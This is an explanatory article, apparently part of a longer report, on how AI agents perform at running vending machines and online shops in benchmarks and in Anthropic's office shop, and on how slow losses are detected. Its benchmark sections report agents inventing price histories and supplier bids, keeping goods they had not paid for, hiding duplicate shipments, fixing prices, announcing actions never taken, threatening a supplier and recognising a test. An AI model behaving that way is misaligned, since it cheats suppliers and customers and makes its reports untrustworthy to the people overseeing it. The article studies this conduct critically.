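The score is net worth at the end, with unsold stock counted at its wholesale price. Each of nine models ran the business five times. One person also ran it for five hours, with the same instructions as the models and no other preparation.

### Three good runs and two failures

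The table shows the person and five of the models. All five are now old, so the results are mainly of historical interest.

| Manager | Average net worth | Worst run | Average items sold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | $2,217.93 | $476.00 | 1,560 |
| o3-mini | $906.86 | $369.05 | 831 |
| One person (a single run) | $844.05 | $844.05 | 344 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | $594.02 | $439.20 | 375 |
| GPT-4o mini | $582.33 | $420.50 | 473 |
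| Claude 3.5 Haiku | $373.36 | $264.00 | 23 |

Sonnet's average is misleading. It made money in three of its five runs, and the other two must have ended between $476 and $500, so the three profitable runs ended at about $3,375 on average. Gains of nearly $3,000 in some runs and losses of a few dollars in others fit a pattern of breakdowns much better than one of small errors.

The person's result is also hard to interpret because it comes from a single run of only 67 days. The person earned about $5 a day after fees, while o3-mini earned about $4 a day if its runs lasted about 107 days, an estimate based on its sales figures. O3-mini probably beat the person's total only because it ran the shop for longer.

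Two gradual problems do appear. GPT-4o mini set its prices too low. It sold more than the person did but made less money. After fees, it earned about 17 cents per item, compared with a dollar for the person, though three of its runs failed early, which accounts for some of the difference.

The other problem was in Sonnet's best run. When the machine ran low, the agent often ordered new goods instead of using what was already in storage. Each order might look sensible to someone who saw only the machine. The run ended with no more than $500 in cash, so it would have shown no profit if the score had counted only money in the bank. Most of its net worth, which was at least $3,375, must have been stock.

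### A delivery that had not arrived

Most of the breakdowns began the same way. The agent ordered goods and received an email with the expected delivery date. On the morning of that date, it told the sub-agent to fill the machine, but the goods weren't due until later that day, so the sub-agent reported an error. The agent only had to wait and try again, but it looked for another explanation instead.

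In one failed run, Sonnet misread the rules and concluded that ten days without sales would end the business. It wrote to managers who did not exist and then announced that it was closing down. When the simulation kept charging $2 a day, Sonnet reported the charges to the FBI as a cybercrime.

Haiku accused a supplier of keeping $272.50 without sending the goods. They had arrived, but after Haiku's only stock check. It emailed the supplier every day with ever shorter deadlines, and finally gave him one second to pay $30,926.50. An o3-mini agent stopped using its tools correctly and spent about 1,300 messages announcing actions it never took.

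By the time of the one-second deadline, Haiku had counted 77 days of fees, or $154. A chart of its net worth would show a slow, steady decline like shop A's. But Haiku would have paid those fees even if it had run the shop perfectly, so what the mistake cost it was the sales it didn't make. At the person's earnings of about $7 a day before fees, 77 idle days would cost about $550. A single false belief explains the whole loss, as at shop C, where the agent forgot one order.

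Haiku made 77 mistakes if we count a decision each time the agent reconsiders the matter, since it thought about the missing goods every day and could have checked the storeroom each time. The loss still isn't cumulative, because no competent manager would threaten a supplier for weeks without looking in the storeroom again.

A few agents did recover. Early in one run, Gemini 2.0 Flash declared that its business had failed, although it could still be saved, and spent hundreds of messages complaining about having nothing to do. Then it reread an old email, noticed that the goods had arrived after it tried to stock them, filled the machine and began selling again.

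### Whether the agents ran out of memory

Backlund and Petersson also asked whether the breakdowns happened because the models had too much text to read. They compared the average day each model's context window filled up with the average day its sales stopped. Sonnet's window was full by day 51, but it kept selling until day 102. Haiku stopped selling on day 8, more than three weeks before its window was full.

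A correlation measures how closely two quantities rise and fall together, on a scale from −1 to 1, where 0 means no straight-line relation. Across the nine models, the correlation between the two dates was 0.167, and Backlund and Petersson concluded that longer input alone couldn't explain the failures.

Nine averages are too few to support a much stronger conclusion. The standard 95% confidence interval around 0.167 runs from about −0.56 to 0.75, or from a moderate negative relation to a strong positive one. The result also depends heavily on one model, Gemini 2.0 Pro, which stopped selling on day 25 although its window took 111 days to fill. Without it, the correlation among the other eight models rises to 0.81.

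Even a correlation of 0.81 would not show that filling the context window causes sales to stop. A model that writes little each day takes longer to fill its window and also completes more days before reaching the 2,000-message limit, so the window would fill late and sales would stop late for the same reason. The averages also combine very different runs. Sonnet's average of day 102 includes one run that lasted only about 18 days.

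Trouble with long input is also different from forgetting. Once the window is full, the amount of text the model reads stays about the same, but it loses more of its past every day. Sonnet's extra 51 days are therefore evidence against trouble with long input but are compatible with forgetting.

Forgetting probably wasn't the main cause, though. GPT-4o mini did worse with a larger context window than with a smaller one, and misreading yesterday's delivery email is a different error from forgetting it.

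### A full year without a breakdown

Later models did much better on the original test. According to Aigazine, Grok 4's worst run ended with $3,333.28, nearly four times the person's result, and on average it kept selling for 99.5% of its time.

Andon Labs made the second version harder. Some suppliers try to cheat the agent, and it has to negotiate lower prices even with the honest ones. Deliveries run late, trusted suppliers go out of business, and customers demand refunds. But the agent also gets better tools for notes and reminders. The score is now only the bank balance after a year.

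In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra led Andon Labs' leaderboard, averaging $15,514.70 (± $1,074) over five runs. GPT-6 Sol came second with $14,428, according to Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026). Newer models haven't always done better. In November, Claude Fable 5.2 placed only 12th, as 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026) reports.

These results are evidence against the idea that small errors must eventually ruin any long task. The argument for that idea is that even a small risk per message adds up. If each message carries a one-in-a-thousand chance of a mistake from which the agent never recovers, the agent has a 14% chance of getting through 2,000 messages without one and a 5% chance of getting through 3,000, which is about the number of messages in the shortest full-year run in Vending-Bench 2.

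But none of Astra's five runs can have collapsed. If one had ended with nothing, the others would have had to average more than $19,000, and the spread would have been at least three times the published figure. Astra therefore handled 15,000 messages, 3,000 in each run, without a fatal mistake, so the chance of one is probably below one in 5,000 per message. Either Astra makes fewer such mistakes than the old models did, or it notices and fixes them. The argument's arithmetic is correct, but it assumes that mistakes are never repaired.

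The better models may still lose a lot through small errors. Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy could earn about $63,000 in the year, according to Epoch AI. No human result backs this figure, so it deserves some caution. If it is roughly right, Astra earned about a quarter of that and missed about $130 a day. Its runs ended fairly close together and far below the estimate, as one would expect from many small errors or one bad habit.

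A habit of small losses is likely to show up in purchasing. Andon Labs found that the best models worked at the same rate all year and bought goods at low prices, but Fable 5.2 bargained weakly and placed orders too small to get wholesale prices. An agent that overpays by 20 cents on each of 4,500 cans loses $900 over the year, although no single order looks alarming.

Fable 5.2 may also have behaved unusually because it recognised the test. It recalled details from the Vending-Bench paper, and it suspected that the suppliers were fake and that customer complaints were part of the test. These suspicions may well have made it order cautiously. The same model later made eleven of the twelve sales in MMM-Bench, where the money was real.

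The balances are also a flawed measure of good management because some models cheated. Opus 5.5 invented price histories to bargain with, GPT-6 Sol kept goods it hadn't paid for, and Grok 4.7 made a written policy of hiding duplicate shipments from suppliers. In a real shop, part of that profit might have gone to repaying suppliers or to legal fees.

### An inventory rule against five agents

*AutoVend* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) provides a strategy that somebody has actually run, which is more convincing than an estimate of what a good strategy would earn. Each agent manages 20 simulated vending machines in factories, homes, hotels, offices and colleges for 180 days. It starts with 40,000 yuan (about $5,700) and can choose from 1,372 products. Sales records from real machines in China helped set the simulated demand.

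The agent orders goods, which arrive at a shared warehouse about three days later. Storage costs 0.03 yuan per item per day, and sending someone to a machine costs 35 yuan. Goods also expire. These costs look small next to 40,000 yuan.

The baseline is an old stock-management method that sets how much of each product to carry by weighing lost sales against surplus, as in the example of the café's bread rolls. It refills the machines weekly, chooses products based on past sales, and tries small price changes to see which earn more. It uses only information that the agents could also get.

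| Manager | Final net assets (yuan) | Gain as a share of the rule's gain | Average fullness of machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 309,350 | 158% | 89% |
| Inventory rule | 210,970 | 100% | 65% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 148,430 | 63% | 61% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 133,920 | 55% | 82% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 103,040 | 37% | 32% |
| Kimi K3 | 91,520 | 30% | 42% |

Every agent made a profit in all three of its runs, but four of the five did worse than the rule in all twelve of their runs, so a few unlucky breakdowns can't explain the shortfall. GLM and Sonnet were also fairly consistent, with a spread of about 11% around their averages, while Kimi's results varied much more.

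Empty machines probably reduced the gains more than spoiled stock did. Sonnet's machines were completely empty on a quarter of all machine-days, sometimes while the missing products were in the warehouse. Spoilage was minor, since no agent lost more than 2% of its goods that way on average. All five agents also chose a less profitable mix of products than the rule did, and Sonnet's mix was only about half as profitable.

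DeepSeek had the opposite problem to Sonnet. It kept its machines well stocked, but the cost of extra storage and visits used up most of the additional profit it made later in the run. It once sent someone back to a college machine a day after the last visit to add four items. The visit cost 35 yuan, and the machine had earned about 5 yuan in between.

A manager might overlook one such visit, but an agent that visited all 20 machines on each of about 120 working days would spend 84,000 yuan, compared with about 18,000 for weekly visits. The 66,000 yuan difference is nearly as large as the gap between DeepSeek and the rule. As far as anyone has reported, DeepSeek didn't visit every machine every day, so this comparison only shows how much a small fee can add up to.

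Kimi is an even clearer example of how small decisions add up to a loss. In one run, it placed the same order for 21 products six times in five weeks. The order included a product that nobody was buying. Kimi already had 2,158 units of it in the warehouse and bought 80 more. Storing the extra 80 cost only 2.40 yuan a day, but storing the whole stock cost about 65. The order was easy to approve based on its size alone, but a quick check of the warehouse records would have shown that it was pointless.

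In 13 of the 15 runs, the agents' assets also grew less per day near the end than near the beginning. Their decisions may have gradually worsened, but the seasons and the stock had changed too, so an agent might have made equally good decisions throughout and still earned less in June than in January.

GPT-6.1 Sol, the only agent to beat the rule, still lost an estimated 30 yuan per machine per day by not charging the best prices for the goods on its shelves. That adds up to about 109,000 yuan over the whole period, more than its lead over the rule. The other agents' pricing errors were much smaller, but agents with half-empty machines have less to lose from bad prices.

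Computing costs did not erase GPT-6.1 Sol's lead. They were roughly $240 per run, less than 1% of what it earned. These costs matter much less in a business with 20 busy machines than they did at the Stockholm café.

### Paying now and finding out later

An agent running a shop can also make small errors because the results of its earlier decisions haven't come in yet. In *E-Commerce Bench*, Fan, Shen and colleagues (2026) gave 18 models 100,000 yuan each to run up to four online stores for a year. Most of the researchers work on Alibaba's Qwen models, some of which were among those tested. The agent pays suppliers immediately, but the sales platform holds customers' money for nine days after shipping, and the agent must then withdraw it. In one ordinary example, the agent pays 2,447 yuan for 40 items and gets the first money back on day 16.

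Ten of the 90 runs ended in bankruptcy, usually because the agent bought stock it couldn't sell. Two of GPT-5.5's five runs went bankrupt on day 17, before the agents had received any money from customers. The other three did very well. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had shown the same split between success and collapse on the first Vending-Bench.

Some of the trouble was easier to avoid. The agents began 177 days with an overdrawn bank account, and on 66 of those days the platform already held enough withdrawable earnings to cover the gap. A business closes after ten overdrawn mornings in a row, so forgetting to withdraw earnings could close even a profitable shop.

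Losses from weak bargaining, by contrast, were small on each deal and never bankrupted anyone. One supplier asked for 149.81 yuan per item but would have accepted 101.27, so an agent that took the first offer paid nearly 50 yuan too much per item. Agents often bought the same item from the same supplier again, which gave them a chance to improve. But 16 of the 18 models paid more on repeat orders, relative to the best price they had already won, than they would have if the prices they got had come in a random order.

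About a quarter of the suppliers were frauds, and some of them sent too few items or defective ones. A second order looks as sensible as the first until those goods arrive and customers start returning them. Of the 1,141 deals that agents made with fraudulent suppliers, 943 involved a supplier and product that the agent dealt with at least twice. Many of the repeat orders probably came after the agent could have noticed the problem. Agents had a tool for tracing returned goods to their suppliers, but the goods were mixed together in the warehouse, so the evidence wasn't always clear.

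Even so, avoiding small losses did not determine which model earned the most. Claude Opus 4.7 was the best bargainer and spent almost nothing on fraudulent suppliers, but finished with 259,000 yuan. GPT-5.6 Sol gave them 18% of its spending and finished with 1.43 million yuan. It bought and sold on a much larger scale, and the extra profit more than covered the losses from its mistakes.

*MerchantBench* (Shi, Tao and colleagues, 2026) followed online shops that hold no stock. When a customer orders something, the shop buys it from a supplier at once and receives the customer's money only after delivery. Refunds and bad reviews come later still. The agent running the shop has to work out which earlier decision caused them, and the agents differed a lot in this. For example, GPT-5.6 Sol replaced a product that caused trouble, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro left its products unchanged after refunds.

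Some agents drew a false conclusion and kept acting on it. In one run, Claude Opus 4.8 decided that removing weak products would send more customers to the remaining ones. It doesn't in this simulation, because each product has its own demand. The agent went from 47 products on day 54 to three on day 322, removing about one every six days. Each removal was plausible, since a sensible shopkeeper drops products that sell badly, but cutting the range to three was absurd. This is one of the clearest cases of cumulative loss in these trials, although a single false belief led to all the removals.

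A mistaken belief does less harm when something soon contradicts it. A Qwen3.7-Max agent stopped adding products three days before what it wrongly thought was the end of the year. When that day passed and the shop was still open, it corrected the mistake. Nothing so obvious contradicted Opus's theory about customers. A Kimi K2.6 agent formed a more damaging belief on day 104, when it concluded that its shop couldn't recover. It then did nothing in two-thirds of its remaining chances to act.

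A simple baseline rule that checked the shop daily and filled empty places from a market report finished with 24,480 yuan, and ten of the 16 combinations of model and scaffolding beat it. This baseline was evidently much weaker than AutoVend's. Three people with no experience of online selling averaged 217,610 yuan, and the best combination reached only 27.3% of that.

About one in eight of the people's orders went wrong, a higher rate than several of the agents had, and the people paid more than twice as much in fines as any agent did on average. But they kept looking for new products all year and handled nearly three times as many orders as the busiest agent. Their fines came to less than 3% of what they had at the end.

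## Why the errors lean the same way, and what reduced them

The people in MerchantBench made many small mistakes and still finished far ahead of the agents. Small mistakes do the most harm when they are biased in the same direction, and in agent-run shops they mostly went against the shop's interests.

### Errors that don't cancel out

*Bias* is the average amount by which decisions fall short of a target, as opposed to random variation around it. Suppose an agent's prices typically miss the right price by about $1 in either direction, and are also 10 cents too low on average. Over n sales, the shortfall is roughly:

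total shortfall ≈ (n × 10 cents) ± (√n × $1)

The random errors partly cancel, so their total grows only with the square root of the number of sales. After 100 sales, the bias has cost $10 and luck typically changes that by about $10, so a lucky shop might have lost nothing. After 10,000 sales, the bias has cost $1,000, and luck typically changes that by only about $100.

Customers can cause losses even when an agent's prices are right on average, because they buy more often when the price is too low. Suppose a snack costs the shop $2 and should sell for $3. An agent that doesn't know the cost quotes $1.50 to ten customers and $4.50 to ten others, so its average quote is right. Only the customers who are quoted $1.50 buy, so the shop loses $5 instead of the $20 it would have earned by selling to all twenty at $3. The agent also gets more chances to correct high prices than low ones, because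 customers rarely complain that a price is too low.

Other errors cost money whether they are too high or too low. If the café in the earlier example orders twenty too many bread rolls on Monday and twenty too few on Tuesday, its average order is right, but it is $90 worse off.

Human managers face these problems too, so a cause can explain why the agents did so badly only if it makes the bias larger or keeps the agent from correcting it. Anthropic, Andon Labs and the researchers behind several simulations have suggested four such causes.

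### Four proposed causes

The best-known explanation is that developers train language models to be helpful assistants, so an agent favours the customer it is talking to over the business it runs. Anthropic raised this after the first month of its office shop, and in December 2025 it again suspected that its agents made business decisions like "a friend who just wants to be nice". Andon Labs came to the same view after watching its own machines, where agents quoted overly optimistic prices and gave discounts despite explicit instructions not to. Those discounts are the best evidence for this cause, because an agent that has been told not to give discounts can refuse one without knowing what the item cost.

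They don't show that training was responsible, though, since a new shop assistant might also give in to a regular customer. Models also don't all lean the same way. ZenML reports that at the Stockholm café, Gemini often agreed to requests such as 99% discounts, while the GPT model that replaced it refused to give free items to an influencer with 17,000 followers who had offered to promote the café.

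Lost memory may also explain why the errors lean the same way. Andon Labs found that agents sometimes gave customers false information about their orders because the correct information no longer fitted in the context window. Forgetting has no obvious direction in general, and the café's agent ordered too much bread on some days and none on others. But forgetting does favor discounts, because an agent that has decided to stop giving them must recall that decision at every request, while customers who want one remember and can ask again next week.

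*EcoGym* (2026) tested memory more directly by adding different memory systems to the same models in three simulated businesses. The memory systems usually helped, but Gemini 3 Pro did worse at simulated freelance work with one of them, and the best system depended on both the model and the task. Memory can also preserve mistakes, so an agent that writes down a false belief and rereads it may do worse than one that forgets it. In MerchantBench, Shi and colleagues used the agents' memory records to trace how local errors became lasting policies.

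The agent may also have no information about what an item cost, as when Anthropic's first agent priced metal cubes. A tool for looking up costs may not be enough. In the simulated shops of *RetailBench* (2026), agents often placed orders and changed prices without important information that their tools could have provided. They relied on obvious signals, such as a supplier's price, and gave too little weight to product quality, returns and expiry dates.

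Finally, an agent may judge each request alone instead of against the month's total. This differs from forgetting, because an agent could have all 200 of shop A's discounts in its notes and never add them up. Better notes wouldn't help that agent, but a running total might.

Nobody seems to have tested this cause separately. The closest evidence comes from Andon Labs, which observed that agents made better decisions when somebody reminded them of their profit goal and asked whether a plan was feasible. After the first month of its own shop, Anthropic proposed having the agent do structured reflection on its business success. But Andon Labs was already sending its agents a daily message asking them to reflect on their goals and actions, and by August 2025 none had made a meaningful profit. A question about a particular policy may work better than a general request to reflect. One such question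 made Anthropic's agent renounce its staff discount, though the effect lasted only days.

### What Anthropic changed

The second phase of Anthropic's office shop is a partial test of these explanations, because most of the changes addressed at least one of them.

| Change | Cause it addresses | How it could help |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.0, then 4.5, instead of 3.7 | Possibly all four | Better judgment in general |
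| Purchase costs always visible in the inventory system | No view of cost | The agent can see when a price is below cost |
| Customer records | Lost memory | The agent can look up customers, suppliers, deliveries and orders |
| Reminders | Lost memory | The agent can return to an unfinished job |
| Links for payment before ordering | Helpfulness | The shop needn't spend its own money on a customer's promise |
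| Required checks of prices and delivery times | No view of cost, and helpfulness | The agent does research before it makes an offer |
| An AI chief executive with sales targets | Judging requests alone, and helpfulness | A second agent compares decisions with a wider goal |

Anthropic didn't train a model specifically to keep shop, and it added no new defences against manipulation.

Anthropic reports that weeks with a negative profit margin largely disappeared as the second phase went on. The Decoder's *Anthropic's AI store makes money while debating eternal transcendence* describes a chart with heavy losses in April and May 2025 and steady weekly profits from October. The chart combines the shops in San Francisco, New York and London, so profits in one city could hide losses in another.

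A profitable week can also hide bad decisions within one shop. Branded stress balls, the most popular custom product, had a margin of more than 40%, while hats with the shop's own name on them sold at a loss of about 50%. If both figures are shares of the selling price, a $10 stress ball earned at least $4 and a $10 hat lost about $5, so the profit on five balls covered the loss on four hats. Anthropic isn't sure why the hats were priced so low. After the losing weeks ended, the agents could therefore still have been making many small mistakes, with good sales making up for the losses.

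### The AI chief executive

Anthropic appointed an agent named Seymour Cash as chief executive, hoping it would stop Claudius, the shopkeeping agent, from giving so much away. Cash could set targets, such as selling 100 items in a week or making no sales at a loss, and Claudius had to report to it on Slack. In one message, Cash announced a quarterly revenue target of $15,000, required its own approval for all financial decisions and banned margins under 50%. The message also misstated the remaining gap to the target by $63.55.

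The margin rule was a good one. If margin means a share of the selling price, an item that cost $2 would sell for at least $4, and even a mistaken 25% discount would leave a profit of $1. If the rule was in force when the shop sold the hats, those sales clearly broke it.

After Cash arrived, the number of discounts fell by about 80% and the number of free items by half. Cash also refused more than 100 of Claudius's requests to treat a customer leniently, but it approved about eight times as many, so it refused only about one in nine. A human boss might approve most of what a sensible employee proposes, but Claudius had given discounts indiscriminately in the first phase, which was one of Anthropic's reasons for appointing Cash.

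Meanwhile, the number of refunds tripled and the number of store credits doubled. A full refund costs the shop four times as much as a 25% discount on the same item, so one unnecessary refund cancels the savings from four avoided discounts.

Whether the shop gave away less overall depends on how much it had been losing in each category. Anthropic published the changes but not the starting amounts. If the average size of each concession stayed the same, then:

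change in total cost = 2R + C − 0.8D − 0.5G

R, C, D and G are the costs of refunds, credits, discounts and giveaways before Cash arrived. The table applies these changes to two imaginary shops that each gave away $300 a month beforehand.

| | Discounts | Giveaways | Refunds | Credits | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shop E, before | $200 | $60 | $20 | $20 | $300 |
| Shop E, after | $40 | $30 | $60 | $40 | $170 |
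| Shop F, before | $100 | $50 | $100 | $50 | $300 |
| Shop F, after | $20 | $25 | $300 | $100 | $445 |

An owner who tracked only discounts would see the same 80% improvement in both shops, although shop F's total losses rose by almost half. Shop F's losses had moved from discounts to a category that nobody tracked.

Cash's targets may have encouraged this. Selling a snack below cost breaks a rule against loss-making sales, but selling it at full price and returning the money the next day does not. Both please the customer, and the refund doesn't count against the sales target. Refunds may also have risen for ordinary reasons, such as higher sales or more late deliveries, and some of them must have been fair. But Anthropic treats the refunds and credits as a replacement for discounts, and thinks the business may have become profitable despite its chief executive.

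A limit on the total value of all concessions would be harder to get around than a limit on discounts. It would also have to cover low opening quotes, since an agent that isn't allowed to take $1 off a $4 snack can offer it for $3 from the start.

### Two agents with the same blind spots

Cash and Claudius ran on the same model, which made Cash a poor check on Claudius. Suppose Claudius wrongly accepts 30% of bad requests, and a reviewer would also accept 30% of them. If their mistakes are unrelated, only 9% of bad requests get past both, but if both are persuaded by the same arguments, the figure stays at 30%. In that case, the reviewer adds running costs without preventing any errors.

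For example, an employee wanted to fix a price for a large purchase of onions in January. Cash suggested 400 pounds at 65 cents a pound, or $260. The shop would pay the difference if the market price rose, and the customer would pay it if the price fell. At 80 cents a pound, the shop would have owed $60. Neither agent objected to making this bet for an office snack shop or noticed that a 1958 US law bans trading in onion futures. Cash cancelled the plan after another employee pointed out the law.

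The agents also encouraged each other. Anthropic's staff sometimes woke to find that the two had spent the night exchanging messages about "eternal transcendence". Andon Labs had noticed that agents wrote longer, less professional messages to each other than to customers. When a customer suggested stocking gym membership cards, for example, a shop agent promised more than $500 a month with "zero risk", and its chief executive agreed enthusiastically.

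Lukas Petersson of Andon Labs discussed the AI chief executive in Latent Space's podcast interview *Reality*. The Indie Feed's *The Real-World AI Frontier* (2026) quotes his hypothesis about AI agents that "deep down they are still helpful assistants", however firmly the prompt gives them another role. This would explain why a chief executive told to be strict approved most requests. Petersson offers it as a guess, and a simpler explanation is that Claudius argued persuasively for its requests and the chief executive saw only Claudius's account.

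Anthropic had more success with Clothius, an agent that designed and ordered custom merchandise. Clothius had its own job instead of supervising Claudius, so Claudius could concentrate on food and drink.

### Why a checklist helped

Anthropic considers the required checks of prices and delivery times one of its most effective changes. Prices went up and waiting times got longer, but the agent's offers became more realistic.

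The checklist works even if the agent is still too eager to please, because Claudius can follow it without refusing anybody. Once it finds out that a cube costs $25, it can offer one for $40, which is both helpful and profitable. A ban on discounts, by contrast, requires the agent to disappoint every customer who asks for one.

A procedure also makes up for poor memory, as long as it stays in the agent's instructions. The agent doesn't need to remember losing money on cubes in April if it has to look up the cost of every new product. Anthropic compares this to the institutional memory that bureaucracy gives a company. The requirement mattered as well as the tools, probably because agents can leave useful tools unused, as they often did in RetailBench.

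The checks can lose sales, because a customer who would have bought an item for delivery on Friday may lose interest on hearing that it will take two weeks. A price check also does little against somebody who invents a reason why the shop must ignore prices altogether, as the Wall Street Journal's reporters did with the improved version of the shop.

### Too many changes at once

None of this shows how much each change contributed, because the changes overlapped and Anthropic had no control group, such as a second shop that kept the old setup. It could have created one when it opened shops in New York and London. If Cash had managed only the New York shop for a month, comparing the two would have given some idea of Cash's effect, though their customers would still have been different.

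Cash mentioned a third-quarter target in a message, so it was at work by September at the latest, but steady weekly profits began only in October. Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5 at the end of September, so the newer model could explain part of the improvement, though the shop might not have switched to it immediately.

Anthropic admits that its staff had also grown tired of pressing Claudius for deals and had moved on to other tricks. Suppose staff once asked for 100 discounts a month and got 50, then later asked for 50 and got ten. Discounts would fall by 80%, but the agent's approval rate would fall only from 50% to 20%. Anthropic says better prompts also reduced the discounts, so Cash deserves even less of the credit.

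Even the tungsten cubes became easier to sell at a profit once Andon Labs bought a laser etching machine, which let the shop add logos itself. This improvement was unrelated to the agents' judgment.

### A model without its business training

Anthropic's release of Claude Opus 4.8 in May 2026 accidentally provided a cleaner comparison. Its predecessor, Opus 4.7, had been trained in business skills and in resisting adversarial agents. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.8 explains that the company removed this training because it had unintentionally contributed to dishonesty and other bad behaviour. The table shows each model's bank balance after a year of Vending-Bench 2. The effort setting controls how much a model reasons before it acts.

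| Model | High effort | Max effort |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7, with business training | $7,971 | $10,937 |
| Opus 4.8, without it | $5,787.43 | $2,992.34 |

Opus 4.8 was the better model on nearly all of Anthropic's other tests, so the drop suggests general ability doesn't automatically make an agent good at business. The missing training probably also helps explain why Opus 4.7 was the best bargainer in E-Commerce Bench.

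Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Opus 4.8 sent about thirty times as much money to fraudulent wholesalers as Opus 4.7 did, including more than $9,000 in one run for a supplier's "membership". Opus 4.7 bargained suppliers down to about half the price that Opus 4.8 accepted. Opus 4.8 also often left its machine mostly empty.

Lack of business skill explains Opus 4.8's mistakes better than the idea that a model is too agreeable unless its developer trains it otherwise. Excessive agreeableness fits its acceptance of bad deals from suppliers. But in a version of the test where agents compete for customers, it also charged far more for a Coke than its rivals and refused to lower the price when sales stopped. An agent that only wanted to please customers would be unlikely to do that.

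Lost information may also have contributed. Opus 4.8 wrote about five times as much reasoning at max effort as at high effort, so the software had to condense its older text more than twice as often. Andon Labs suspects that the agent lost useful information each time. The gap between the two models is about $2,200 at high effort and $7,900 at max effort. If Andon Labs is right, lost information explains much of the larger gap, and the smaller gap is a better estimate of the training's effect. Even that estimate is rough, because the two models may differ in other ways.

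Andon Labs found none of the lying or power-seeking in Opus 4.8 that it had seen in other recent Claude models, although Opus 4.8 still sometimes agreed with competitors to fix prices. Anthropic said it was working on training that would improve business skills without making the model dishonest. That August, according to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026), Claude Opus 5 reached an average of $11,182, a record at the time, but it invented supplier bids, so it may be easier to train an agent to stop giving money away than to keep it honest as it does.

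### Could a person do better?

Four days after Andon Labs published its results for Opus 4.8, Petersson spoke at a Fortune conference about the vending machine in Anthropic's office. Lichtenberg quotes him as saying that after six months it was doing so well that it had become a bit boring. After a year, he said, "I don't actually think humans can do much better."

Petersson is the co-founder and chief executive of Andon Labs, which runs the machine. He has seen more of its records than almost anybody, but he benefits if companies believe that AI can run a business. At the same event, he advised large companies to let an AI run a shadow copy of their operations, which resembles the digital clones his company builds. However, Andon Labs has published many of its agents' worst failures, and he told the audience that an agent handling a hundred requests at once gets overwhelmed.

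The steady profits from October 2025 support the first half of his remark. Testing the second half requires a comparison with a person, and nobody has published one for the office shop. Andon Labs' figures for the simulated machine suggest the opposite, since Opus 4.7's best result there was about a sixth of the company's estimate for a strong human strategy.

Both could be true if an office vending machine has little room for improvement. Suppose a perfect manager could earn $50 a week from it and the agent earns $45. No person could then do much better, but that would be little evidence of how the agent would do at a café, where the possible losses are larger and harder to reverse. Petersson made a similar distinction when he estimated that AI was zero years away from replacing people in a vending business, two years away at a company like Walmart and five in health care.

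The agents in Anthropic's office also had a lot of help from people, who approved purchases, stocked shelves, and helped them get out of awkward deals with customers. A fair comparison would give a human manager the same help and charge the agent for the time people spent correcting it.

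## How soon a slow loss can be noticed

People can correct an agent's losses only after someone notices them. Some losses are visible on a single receipt, but normal variation in sales hides others for hundreds or thousands of transactions.

### What one transaction can reveal

If a shop records what it paid for each item, its checkout software can block every sale below cost. Anthropic made purchase costs visible to its agent, but the agent still had to act on them. A checkout rule would have stopped the first sale of a hat at a loss, whatever the agent thought of the price.

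The rule doesn't catch everything. A $4 drink that cost $2 still makes a profit after one of shop A's $1.50 discounts, so the sale goes through. A full-price sale also goes through, even if the agent refunds it the next day.

Orders are harder to check than sales, because an order for 3,000 napkins looks the same whether it is the first or the fifth. A useful rule has to compare the order with the stock and recent sales. For example, it could pause any order for a product if the shop already has enough to last 60 days. That would have stopped the AutoVend agent that ordered 80 more units of a product nobody was buying, because with no sales the existing stock would have lasted more than 60 days. But the rule needs an accurate stock count, which the Wall Street Journal's machine couldn't provide because it had no sensors or door locks.

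Rejecting an agent's bad requests doesn't necessarily end the habit behind them. Shi and colleagues describe a run in which an agent using the model GLM-5.3-Flash made four requests to restock machines with four units each of a product, when the warehouse had only three left. The software rejected all four, and the agent put the three units into one machine. Five days later it made the same requests, got the same rejections and made the same fix. These mistakes cost almost nothing, but an owner would have had to count the rejections to notice the habit.

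### Why the books run late

A loss can also take weeks to appear in the accounts. AutoVend values unsold goods at their purchase price until they expire, 30 or 90 days after they reach the warehouse. Suppose that on day 95 an agent orders a product with a 90-day life, and nobody buys it. The goods arrive on day 98 and keep their full value in the accounts until day 188. The simulation ends on day 180, so the mistake affects the score only through storage fees.

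Advance payments also delay when a loss shows. The Stockholm café sold 300 prepaid coffee codes for $952, according to PYMNTS, or about $3.17 a coffee. If a coffee costs $4 to make, including the barista's time, the café loses about $250 on the deal. But its bank balance goes up by $952 on the day of the sale, and the loss appears only as customers use their codes.

Refunds also arrive late. A shop that refunds customers two weeks after a sale will overstate this week's profit, and by more if refunds are becoming more common, as happened under Anthropic's AI chief executive.

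Accountants have standard remedies for all three delays. They lower the recorded value of goods that aren't selling, treat unused credit as a debt, and set aside part of today's revenue for future refunds. Each remedy depends on an estimate. If a shop sets aside 5% for refunds because that used to be enough, and refunds then triple, the accounts will overstate profit until somebody raises the percentage.

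### How many sales it takes

Even perfect, up-to-date books don't settle whether a bad month was bad luck. Suppose each sale earns b less than it should on average. Individual sales vary around that average, and the standard deviation, σ, measures by how much. After n sales, the total shortfall is about bn, while luck typically moves the total by about σ√n. The shortfall stands out once it is z times as large as the effect of luck:

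bn = zσ√n, so n = (zσ/b)²

By then the shop has lost:

bn = z²σ²/b

The table uses σ = $2 and z = 3, a common choice because luck alone produces a total that bad only about once in 740 tries. The last column assumes 12 sales a day, which is about the average for the 99 real machines behind AutoVend (220,128 units in six months).

| Average shortfall per sale (b) | Sales needed | Loss by then | Time at 12 sales a day |
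|---|---|---|---|
| $1.00 | 36 | $36 | 3 days |
| $0.30 | 400 | $120 | 33 days |
| $0.10 | 3,600 | $360 | 300 days |
| $0.03 | 40,000 | $1,200 | 9 years |

An error a third as large takes nine times as many sales to detect, and the shop loses three times as much money before it is detected. So the smaller an agent's typical error, the more the shop will have lost by the time its owner can be confident that the error exists.

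These figures are also a little optimistic. After 400 sales, a 30-cent shortfall has only an even chance of crossing the line, because good luck may have hidden part of the loss. The owner needs about 1,100 sales for a 98% chance, and by then the shop has lost about $333.

The formula makes several assumptions, none of which is quite true of a real shop: that sales are independent, that the owner knows both σ and the right average profit, and that the owner looks only once, at a time chosen in advance.

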